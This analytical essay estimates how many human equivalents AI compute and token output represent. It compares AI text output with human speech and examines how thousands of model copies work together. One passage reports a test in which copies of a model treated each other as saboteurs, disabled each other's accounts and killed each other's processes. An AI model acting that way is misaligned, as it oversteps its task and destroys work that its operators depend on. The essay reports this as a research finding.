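An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for companies that use the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. The researchers combined both methods and settled on 19 trillion.

The human side starts from the speed of thought, because people think many more words than they speak or write. The estimate assumes 380 words a minute over an eight-hour day, or about 240,000 tokens:

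19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 does as much work as a token of human thought. For software, at least, it usually does less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them programming tasks and compares the results with how long each task takes a skilled person. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, such as finding the bug in a program. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough to do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

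The published figure of 7 million combines the two calculations. The researchers didn't rely on METR's tasks alone because the exchange rate between tokens and human time varies with the job. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. A better model might also solve the same bug with a tenth of the tokens, in which case the same chips would count as ten times as many workers.

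Both calculations assume that people think in words at a steady pace. A word count misses the useful work of someone who stares at a diagram for ten minutes and then sees the fault. METR's comparison largely avoids this problem because it starts from finished tasks.

### Why the brain count comes out lower

The same post divides OpenAI's compute by the brain's. A budget of 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s, enough for roughly 100,000 human equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate of 7 million digital workers is only 70 times larger. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of 50 million.

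Part of the 70-fold gap comes from working hours. Computing equivalent to one brain can run day and night, covering three eight-hour shifts. Counting shifts raises the estimate from 100,000 people to about 350,000 workers and cuts the gap to roughly 20-fold. The rest comes from the methods' different assumptions about how much arithmetic one person's working day takes.

| What stands for a day's work | FLOP per eight-hour day |
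|---|---|
| A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9×10^19 |
| GPT-5 writing at the speed of human thought | 2.4×10^16 to 1.4×10^17 |
| GPT-5 doing eight hours of METR's tasks | 8×10^16 to 4.8×10^18 |

GPT-5 needs 10^12 to 5×10^12 FLOP/s to write as fast as a person thinks, which is at most a two-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. On METR's tasks, it used from a sixth to less than a three-hundredth of the computation a brain would perform in the same number of hours.

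That doesn't show that Carlsmith's figure is too high, since it has to cover everything a brain can do. While a programmer debugs, their brain also processes vision and controls the body, whether or not the job needs it. A model runs only the arithmetic that produces the answer. The brain figure is therefore the more cautious guide to what a machine would need to replace a person entirely, while the task figure better indicates how much work the chips can do now.

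The task figure is more relevant to Hotz's purposes, since writing posts and scripts needs only part of what a brain can do. But METR tested software tasks, and nobody can test whether a video or a political message is finished the way they can test a program.

### What the newest chips could write

OpenAI is only one company, and it also used its chips for many other things. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they were used for nothing else. The estimate covers 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights.

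The number of human equivalents depends heavily on how much the model has to read. It first processes the whole prompt, which is fast because the chips handle all the tokens in parallel. It then writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory at each step. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes and a rack of 72 chips moves 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Each fetch can serve hundreds of users at once.

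But the rack must also fetch a record of each user's text so far, which other users can't share. This record takes about 280 megabytes for a conversation of 8,500 tokens and about 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000 tokens, a length that is common when a model works through a large body of code. The model also has to read all that text first.

Real hardware is slower than these calculations suggest. After a comparison with 111 benchmark runs, the estimate for a rack of GB200 chips fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. With that correction, all the chips together could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second.

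The table converts this output into human equivalents, first at 240,000 tokens per person per day and then at the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 would need for a day of METR's tasks.

| Read for every 1,000 tokens written | Tokens written per second | People at the speed of thought | Workers at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
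| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 million to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 180 million | 5 million to 54 million |

At the end of 2025, fewer than half the world's AI chips could produce nearly a humanity of verbal thought, by the count in the top row. Dividing the same chips' computing power by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's gives about 8 million people, a thousandth as many.

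The top row best describes short exchanges, such as answering a question or writing a post. Debugging a large program is closer to the bottom row, where METR's rate gives at most 54 million workers. The METR column assumes that Kimi would need as many tokens as GPT-5 did, which may not be true.

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model. Writing a humanity of thought takes about 22 billion tokens a second, so the newest chips would reach that output in early 2029 even with the longest prompts. At the least favourable of METR's rates, they would reach it at the end of 2031.

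Growth could also be faster, because newer chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in raw arithmetic. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold over the same year. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would miss that difference.

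### Copies from the training hardware

Many forecasts of how many AIs the world will have start from training instead. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, and the developer still has the chips afterwards. The number of copies they could run is:

copies = C ÷ (f × t)

Here C is the training total in FLOP, f is the FLOP/s that one copy needs, and t is how long the copies run, in seconds. Suppose C is 10^26 FLOP, the size of today's large training runs by Suleyman's account, and each copy writes at the speed of human thought with a model the size of GPT-5. Over one year (3.15×10^7 seconds):

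10^26 ÷ (5×10^12 × 3.15×10^7) ≈ 630,000 copies

The low estimate of GPT-5's size gives about 3.8 million copies for a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once, because they would have performed C in a quarter of a year. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s in the formula instead gives only about 3,200 copies for a year.

Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running it takes two. The compute used to train a model can therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever its size. The compute used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could generate 60 trillion, which at 240,000 a day is 250 million working days, or a million working years.

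The shortcut is less reliable than it used to be. Developers now train models largely by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which adds to total training compute without enlarging the text dataset. Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at training, so a real cluster would run fewer copies than the formula predicts.

Several well-known forecasts use similar reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Several hundred million years is about 10^16 seconds, so training would have to take 10^16 times as much computation as running one copy for a second, for instance 10^30 FLOP for copies that need 10^14 FLOP/s. For GPT-5 at the speed of thought, a training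 run of 10^26 FLOP gives a ratio of at most about 10^14, roughly a hundredth of Karnofsky's.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a more modest forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). He expected the developer of a leading model in 2030 to have enough compute for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. He also expected the model to work about five times as fast as a person.

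Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his estimate on the chips that companies would be running rather than on one training run. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts fleets of tens of millions of chips by 2027, enough to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers working day and night. It assumes people think at about 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of the rate in the digital-worker estimate, and the lower rate alone makes the number of researchers five times higher.

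In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected computing clusters in about 2027 to run millions of copies of a model, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagined that country with 50 million people.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, a fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of its best model in March 2027, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The accompanying *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, counting only chips at least a quarter as efficient as the H100.

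| Forecast | Date it describes | Copies or work | Speed of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | First human-level AI | Several hundred million copies for a year | Human |
| Steinhardt | 2030 | 1.8 million years of human work | 5 times human |
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | 100 million researcher-equivalents | Human, then faster |
| Amodei | About 2027 | Millions of copies | 10 to 100 times human |
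| AI 2027 | March 2027 | 200,000 copies | 30 times human |

Speed accounts for some of the spread. In hours of thinking, 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed equal 6 million people, and a million copies at 100 times human speed equal 100 million. A company can often give each copy more hardware to get answers sooner, or run more copies at lower speed, which usually produces more tokens in total.

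The supply of AI chips is growing at least as fast as these forecasts predicted. AI 2027 assumed the world's total would grow 2.25-fold a year, and it tripled in 2025. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers will have sold about 49 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and pass 100 million before the end of 2027.

No single developer has tens of millions yet. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Outside forecasts of its power supply suggest another fourfold rise, to about 7 million, by the end of 2026.

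OpenAI may still have enough computing power to run Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers. At 100 tokens a minute each, they would need about 170 million tokens a second. Half of OpenAI's 7 million H100-equivalents, running a model like Kimi, could generate at least 200 million. But if each researcher needs as many tokens as GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, the total rises to between 3 and 28 billion a second, which OpenAI could reach only with short prompts, if at all.

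### Idle chips, other uses and missing skills

A count that multiplies chips by their rated speed assumes that they all run at full speed and do nothing but produce output. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If half the world's chips run finished models, at the 5% to 30% of rated speed used in the digital-worker estimate, the count for July's chips at 10^15 FLOP/s per person falls from 44 million people to between 1 and 7 million. The OpenAI estimate and the token figures based on usage already include both corrections. The token figures for the world's newest chips account for the lower speed but assume that every chip is producing output.

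Many AI chips don't run language models. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and the AI labs of Meta and SpaceX) together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of those in operation. The rest served smaller developers and cloud customers, generated images and audio, or ran scientific models.

A good part of the computing also went into choosing what people see. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to recommending posts and advertisements. The system behind an Instagram feed is a large neural network of the same general kind as a chatbot. Hotz imagined a hundred humanities making content, but some of the computing that affects what people watch only selects content, so a count of generated tokens leaves it out.

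More chips can't make up for skills that a model lacks. Epoch AI limits its estimate of 7 million digital workers to tasks that AI can perform, and says some tasks were beyond 2025 models however much computing they used. AI is cheap when it can do the work. An hour-long METR task cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. But if a person still has to do a tenth of every job, 7 million digital workers would need nearly 800,000 people to do that share.

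## AI's words against humanity's words

Comparing the number of words that AI models and people produce in a day doesn't require an estimate of how many FLOP/s a brain is worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2024 that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and all the people on Earth about 100 trillion, a thousand times as many (Griffin, 2024, *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says*).

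By August 2025 Altman expected ChatGPT to overtake humanity "at some point, if we stay on our growth rate", according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). That December, he guessed in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that an AI company might be generating something like 10 trillion tokens a day (*Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, Kantrowitz, 2025). *Output per frontier AI model*, a log of such statements, records his prediction that one company's models would write more than all of humanity, "And then 10 times that, and then 100 times that." Hotz's threshold is also a hundred times humanity, but in compute rather than text.

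Ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words. If both of Altman's figures are roughly right, a leading company's output grew 75-fold in 22 months, or a little over tenfold a year. At that rate, one company would match Altman's figure of 100 trillion words for humanity about thirteen months later, in early 2027. But Altman gave these round numbers in passing, and the figures for AI and humanity both need checking.

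### What people say and write in a day

The best evidence on speech comes from recorders that people wear. Pfeifer and Mehl (2026), in *Sliding Into Silence*, draw on 22 studies with 2,197 participants. The device switches itself on for short stretches through the day, and researchers transcribe the clips, count the wearer's words and scale up to a full waking day. The average was 12,792 words, which for the whole world gives:

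12,792 × 8.3 billion people ≈ 106 trillion words a day

106 trillion × 1.33 tokens per word ≈ 141 trillion tokens a day

Altman's 100 trillion words was therefore a good guess. The 106 trillion is probably somewhat high, because daily speech fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, and an average over the whole period overstates how much people spoke at the end of it. According to the paper's subtitle, each person's daily total fell by 300 words a year. Another seven years at that rate would remove a further 17 trillion words a day worldwide, though nobody has shown that the decline continued. The participants also came from only a handful of countries, and multiplying their average by the world's population assumes that babies talk as much as everyone else. Together these corrections might lower the total by a quarter or a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about AI's output.

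Nobody has measured the world's writing as directly. In an analysis that also predicts when AI's output will pass humanity's, Alan Thompson, a consultant who tracks AI models, estimates that people write an average of 3,000 words a day, including typing (Thompson, 2026). That seems high for a world average, because at 40 words a minute everyone on Earth, including infants and people who can't read, would have to type for 75 minutes a day. An average of 500 words may be closer, though that is also a guess.

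| What counts as human output | Words per person per day | Tokens per day worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, lower guess | 500 | 5.5 trillion |
| Writing, Thompson's assumption | 3,000 | 33 trillion |
| Speech | 12,792 | 141 trillion |
| Speech plus 3,000 words of writing | 15,792 | 174 trillion |
| Silent verbal thought, eight hours | about 180,000 | 2,000 trillion |

The last row uses 380 words a minute, the speed of thought from Epoch AI's digital-worker estimate. People are awake for more than eight hours a day, so the total could be twice as high. It could also be much lower, since much of thinking doesn't happen in words.

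Almost all human speech goes unrecorded. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train their models on, holds at least 100 trillion tokens, including junk and duplicates, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024). People speak roughly that much every day. AI could therefore produce far more text than people write and still produce fewer words than they speak.

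### What companies and countries report

Google publishes the most complete company total. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that its products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The latest figure comes to about 107 trillion tokens a day.

Google also reports how many tokens pass through its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use its models. In May, the API handled 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day. By October, it handled nearly 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The monthly total covers all of Google's products and presumably includes the API already, so adding the two would count the same tokens twice. But if the rest of Google's token use grew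 as fast as the API's between May and October, the company's total rose to about 180 trillion a day.

China has two national totals for daily token use in June 2026, and one is nearly three times the other. On 25 August, CCTV Finance, the state broadcaster's business service, reported almost 175 trillion tokens a day, citing the National Data Administration, the government agency responsible for data policy. It calculated that this was 125,000 tokens per person in China. China Times' *我国日均词元调用量激增至近175万亿* (2026) carried the report. Two days later, CCTV Finance reported that the daily total for the same month had passed 500 trillion, and Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* carried that report.

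Research institutes linked to China's industry ministry disagree in the same way. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put June's total at about 500 trillion, nearly four times the level of December 2025, according to Eastmoney's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显* (2026). The CCID institute was still using 175 trillion at the end of October, in a report that also found China's inference data had exceeded its training data for the first time, according to IT Home's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).

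The higher figure is more believable. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said its Doubao model was handling 180 trillion tokens a day in June. That is more than the lower figure of 175 trillion for all of China, and one company can't process more than its whole country unless the national count leaves something out. At a July briefing, an official of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) also spoke of several hundred trillion tokens a day, a phrase unlikely to describe 175 trillion.

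Still, 175 trillion doesn't look like a misprint, because it fits the growth in the National Data Administration's earlier figures. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives those figures as 100 trillion for the end of 2025 and 140 trillion for March 2026. The academy's figures imply about 125 trillion in December and, at steady growth, 250 trillion in March. The administration and the academy probably count different sets of services.

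Public figures for American companies other than Google are older and less complete. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), reports that OpenAI handled 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or 6 billion a minute. That probably covers only OpenAI's API, not ChatGPT. The same article reports that Microsoft processed over 500 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, or about 2.8 trillion a day. The two companies' figures may overlap, because some of Microsoft's tokens come from OpenAI models that it sells to its own customers.

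The same tokens can also appear in both a customer's total and its supplier's. Thompson reports that Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens of Anthropic's Claude in 30 days, which any count for Anthropic should also include. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, handles about 3 trillion tokens a day, which the companies running the models may also count.

Adding Google's total for May to China's for June involves little double counting, because Google doesn't offer its models in mainland China:

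107 trillion + 175 trillion = 282 trillion tokens a day

107 trillion + 500 trillion = 607 trillion tokens a day

Both sums are too low for the world as a whole, since they leave out OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

### How much of the total the models write

All these totals count tokens processed, including everything the models read. TechNode's English-language report describes China's 500 trillion as a measure of aggregate processing. Comparing that figure with human speech therefore compares what models read and write with only what people say.

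A like-for-like comparison would also count the words people take in. Educating Silicon estimates that a keen reader has taken in 100 to 200 million words by the age of 20, or about 14,000 to 27,000 a day. If everyone took in words at that rate, the total would be 150 to 300 trillion tokens a day, and adding speech and writing would bring it to between 325 and 475 trillion. On this definition, whether AI had passed humanity by mid-2026 depends on which Chinese figure is right, because the lower AI total of 282 trillion is below that range and the higher total of 607 trillion is above it.

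Comparing the words produced requires knowing what share of processed tokens the models generate, which the companies don't publish. Thompson assumes 25%, which he considers typical of chat. He checks this by dividing about 300 trillion output tokens a month by a total of 1.3 quadrillion, which gives 23%. But the output figure is OpenAI's and the total is Google's, so the result doesn't describe either company.

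The generated share is probably much lower when a model works as an agent. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps and, before each step, rereads everything it has written so far. It processes 1,275,000 tokens to write 50,000, so the generated share is 4%. In the workloads that Epoch AI used to estimate how much the newest Nvidia chips could write, the share ranges from 11% for short exchanges to under 1% for long coding sessions.

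Agents also account for much of the recent growth. Securities Times describes them as repeatedly searching, reading context and calling other software within a single task. The total a company's models process can therefore grow tenfold while the amount they write grows much less.

One person running many agents can use billions of tokens a month. Altman said in June 2026 that the heaviest user inside OpenAI was using about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone outside the company used even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is as many tokens as 195,000 people speak in a month. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion in 30 days that spring. Nobody could read even a thousandth of either amount in a month.

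### The comparison at three generated shares

The table applies generated shares of 10%, 25% and 50% to both totals. It puts the world's writing at 33 trillion tokens a day, based on Thompson's figure of 3,000 words per person.

| Generated share | With China at 175 trillion | With China at 500 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 trillion: less than people write | 61 trillion: more than people write, less than they say |
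| 25% | 71 trillion: more than people write, less than they say | 152 trillion: more than people say |
| 50% | 141 trillion: about as much as people say | 304 trillion: more than people say and write combined |

AI most clearly exceeds humanity in the amount it writes. It falls short in only one case, by 5 trillion tokens a day, and OpenAI, one of the companies missing from the total, probably generates more than that alone. If people each write 500 words a day, AI writes more than they do even on the lower total with a generated share of 2%.

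The comparison with speech is much closer. With the higher Chinese total, AI had passed speech by mid-2026 if models generate at least 23% of the tokens they process. With the lower total, they would have to generate half, which is unlikely because so much of what they process is input. Including companies missing from the count would lower both thresholds. At a 25% share and the lower total, those companies would have to generate about 71 trillion tokens a day combined for AI to match speech. That is seven times what Altman thought one company was generating six months earlier.

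These figures are for May and June, and the totals have risen since. If Google reached 180 trillion a day in October and each Chinese series kept growing at its most recent rate, the combined totals would be about 415 trillion and 1,440 trillion a day. AI would then match human speech if it generated 34% of the first total or 10% of the second. If China's higher figure is right and its growth continued, then by autumn 2026 AI was probably writing more words than people spoke. The riskiest assumption is that usage in the academy's series kept quadrupling every six months.

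Chip capacity limits these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, if used for nothing else, could have generated between 43 trillion tokens a day with very long prompts and 1,700 trillion with short ones. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects, the range in mid-2026 would be about 80 trillion to 3,100 trillion. The newest chips could therefore have generated 152 trillion tokens a day with short prompts, but not with the longest ones.

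### Text that somebody sees

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and most products hide or condense this text. Its tokens still count as generated even when nobody sees them. Thompson says that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query as ordinary models.

In October 2025, ByteDance let Doubao's customers choose how long the model reasons. At the low setting, the model wrote 77.5% fewer tokens than before with no loss of quality, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (datayuan, 2025). At least three quarters of the previous output was therefore unnecessary for the result, and most of that excess was presumably reasoning.

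Customers had been using the reasoning mode only 18% of the time, because it was slow and expensive. If an ordinary answer takes one unit of text and a reasoned one takes 4.4 (the ratio that a 77.5% cut implies), then 100 requests produce about 162 units, of which 100, or 62%, are visible answers. If a reasoned answer takes 10 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, the visible share would fall to 38%, and at 40 times it would fall to 12%.

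Applying these percentages to the 152 trillion tokens in the table gives 19 to 94 trillion tokens of finished answers a day. That is between a little over half and nearly three times what people write, but less than what they say aloud, even at the high end. Customers have probably moved towards more reasoning since 2025, which would lower the share of finished answers further. Many finished answers also go straight into other software, and how much of the rest anyone publishes is a separate question.

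Leaving out hidden reasoning is right if the worry is a flood of text. A comparison of thinking should include that reasoning, but it should also include people's silent thought, not just the words they say aloud. That silent thought comes to around 2,000 trillion tokens a day, and the 152 trillion would be less than 8% of it.

Converting tokens into words adds another error. The usual rule of three quarters of a word per token applies to English, but Chinese models supply most of the higher total. According to People's Daily (2026), a Chinese character takes one or two tokens, and many Chinese words have two characters. At that rate, 100 tokens hold 25 to 50 two-character words, compared with 75 English words, though newer models often fit more than one character into a token. Pichai also defines tokens as units of data, which can be pieces of an image or a recording as well as text.

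### Testing Thompson's dates

Thompson predicted in February 2026 that the combined output of all AI models would pass human speech and writing by June, and that a single company's output would do so by January 2027. He estimated that the world's models were generating about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, nearly half of them in China, and assumed that output would grow tenfold each year. At that rate, AI output reaches his total for humans, 176 trillion tokens a day, after five and a half months.

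Several of the inputs are weak. Where companies gave no token figures, he inferred them from revenue or the number of chips, and where they gave only processed totals, he applied the 25% share. His human total also varies. In his chart of AI's growth, he assumes 20,000 words a person instead of 16,000, which makes 213 trillion tokens.

Fast growth makes these errors matter less for the crossing date. At tenfold growth a year, the larger human total delays the crossing by only a month, and a generated share of 10% instead of 25% delays it by about five months, from June to November. The growth rate is the assumption that most needs testing, and the evidence since February is mixed. Google's total grew nearly sevenfold in the year to May 2026, after a fiftyfold rise the year before, and its API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October. Doubao grew more than tenfold in the year to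 June, and the academy's figures for China imply sixteenfold growth a year.

His June date is probably right if the higher total for China is correct and models generate a quarter of the tokens they process. In that case, Google and China together generated 152 trillion tokens a day, and the companies missing from the count needed to add only 24 trillion. They probably did, since Epoch AI had estimated OpenAI's output alone at 19 trillion a day in 2025. With the lower total for China, the missing companies would have needed to add more than 100 trillion, so the crossing almost certainly came after June.

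The date when a single company's AI will write more than humanity speaks is easier to track, because ByteDance publishes its own total. In June, Doubao processed 180 trillion tokens a day, more than the 141 trillion that humanity speaks, but most of them were probably text that the model read. If it wrote 25% of them, its output was 45 trillion a day. If that output keeps growing tenfold a year, it will pass human speech at about the end of 2026, or in the spring of 2027 if the share is only 10%. Altman's prediction that one company would out-produce humanity may therefore come true within months, though perhaps not for his company, and most of the text would be reasoning, code and messages between programs.

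A hundred times human speech would be about 14 quadrillion tokens a day. If AI's output grew tenfold a year, it would reach that level two years after matching human speech, but hardware is unlikely to allow such fast growth. If output grew only as fast as Epoch AI expects the newest chips' capacity to grow, the hundredfold increase would take nearly four years. Smaller or more efficient models could shorten that time, as could using chips that now sit idle or do other work.

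## What changes when thousands of copies run at once

When AI output is measured in human equivalents, a million copies of a model count as a million people. That is roughly accurate for some jobs, but in others a million copies can do no more than a handful of people. Much depends on how well the job splits into parts and how often the copies make the same mistake.

### Faster, more numerous or better minds

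In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could surpass a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that each kind suits different tasks but could eventually lead to the others.

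Hotz's units combine the number of minds with their speed. A hundred humanities of compute could run 800 billion minds at human speed or 8 billion at a hundred times human speed, and the fast minds would often be more useful. In the summary's example, someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people looking for it in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. A fast mind also doesn't have to divide up the work or explain itself to colleagues. A group's main advantage is that its members know different things and try different approaches, but copies of one model differ less in these ways than people do.

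Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a group that far outperforms every existing cognitive system across many general domains, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. Under this definition, a million copies that only matched a million people would not qualify.

Even with people, it is unclear how much extra minds add. One commenter on the reading group's summary counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the commenter thought the number of scientists had grown. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries were gone. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a sheet of the material and a few wires, but within years a publishable one had become "insanely hard". If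 that explains the decline, the extra scientists were still useful, because fewer would have made even less progress on the hard problems that remained.

### What copies can do that people cannot

A developer with enough chips can start 10,000 trained copies of a model at once and run them day and night.

OpenAI did this in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians hadn't known whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's system proved that such a flow can reach infinite speed, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

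OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran groups of agents, all copies of a new internal model, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When further training produced a better version of the model, they switched the agents to it partway through. No employer could reassign thousands of human specialists, give them all the same insight and improve their mental abilities within a week.

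Copies don't automatically share what they learn. Each one has only the information in its weights and in the text it has read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts available to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts available to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of most Claude models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, whereas a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running the newer Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Human groups fail in the same way, because discussion tends to centre on what everyone already knows.

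Identical weights don't guarantee identical aims. Bostrom listed goals that align well with one another among the possible advantages of duplicated minds. Anthropic had three copies of one model translate the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. The copies took each other for saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but with two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled.

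### 440 working years in under four days

The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came 88 hours after the first agents started:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 ÷ 2,000 hours in a working year = 440 working years

This is an upper limit for that group, because OpenAI moved some agents in after the start. It also assumes that an agent does as much in an hour as a person. The number of tokens can help check that assumption. OpenAI says the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about 2,200 working years at Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens a day for human thought. It is 65 to 650 working years at GPT-5's rate on METR's programming tasks, where a day's work took 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

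The work was cheap by any of these measures. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the total was $5 million, each of the 440 working years cost about $11,000.

The result shows that thousands of copies can work on one hard problem for days and produce a correct answer that people had not found. Nobody has tested whether 440 mathematicians would have needed a year to find it, or whether one agent would have needed 440 years.

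The model's ability may have mattered more than the number of copies. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time. The 100 agents that solved the problem without viscosity, which had also been open for a long time, used about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years. OpenAI hasn't reported how far 100 agents would have got with Navier–Stokes.

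The agents also built on human work. They could search a stored copy of the internet, and Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the agents used. People chose the problems and decided when to move agents between them. The total effort was larger than 880,000 agent-hours, because the agents wrote another 170 billion tokens on other problems. OpenAI reported only one other solution from the effort, the one for fluids without viscosity.

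Mathematics suits large numbers of copies particularly well because software can check a finished proof. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

When results can be checked automatically, nobody has to read the failed attempts. But with a political message or a piece of strategic advice, someone still has to work out which of 10,000 attempts is any good.

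### Steps that have to wait for other steps

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a job speeds up when more processors share it. The same formula applies to copies of a model:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Running more copies speeds up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time. The rest has to happen in sequence and takes as long as ever. If 5% of a job is sequential, ten copies finish 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 16.8 times as fast, and 10,000 finish just under 20 times as fast. No number of copies can finish more than 20 times as fast. If half the job is sequential, the limit is twice as fast.

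By this formula, if a single agent would have needed the full 880,000 hours to do the work that thousands of agents finished in 88, at most 88 of those hours, or 0.01%, could have been sequential. A single agent would probably have needed much less time, because thousands of agents exploring at once are bound to repeat some of each other's work.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming jobs, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. Teams sped up most when 18 of the 20 jobs were independent, and hardly at all when 16 depended on one another. Even with mostly independent jobs, the average speedup was only about 2.2-fold. This was below Amdahl's limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to that limit.

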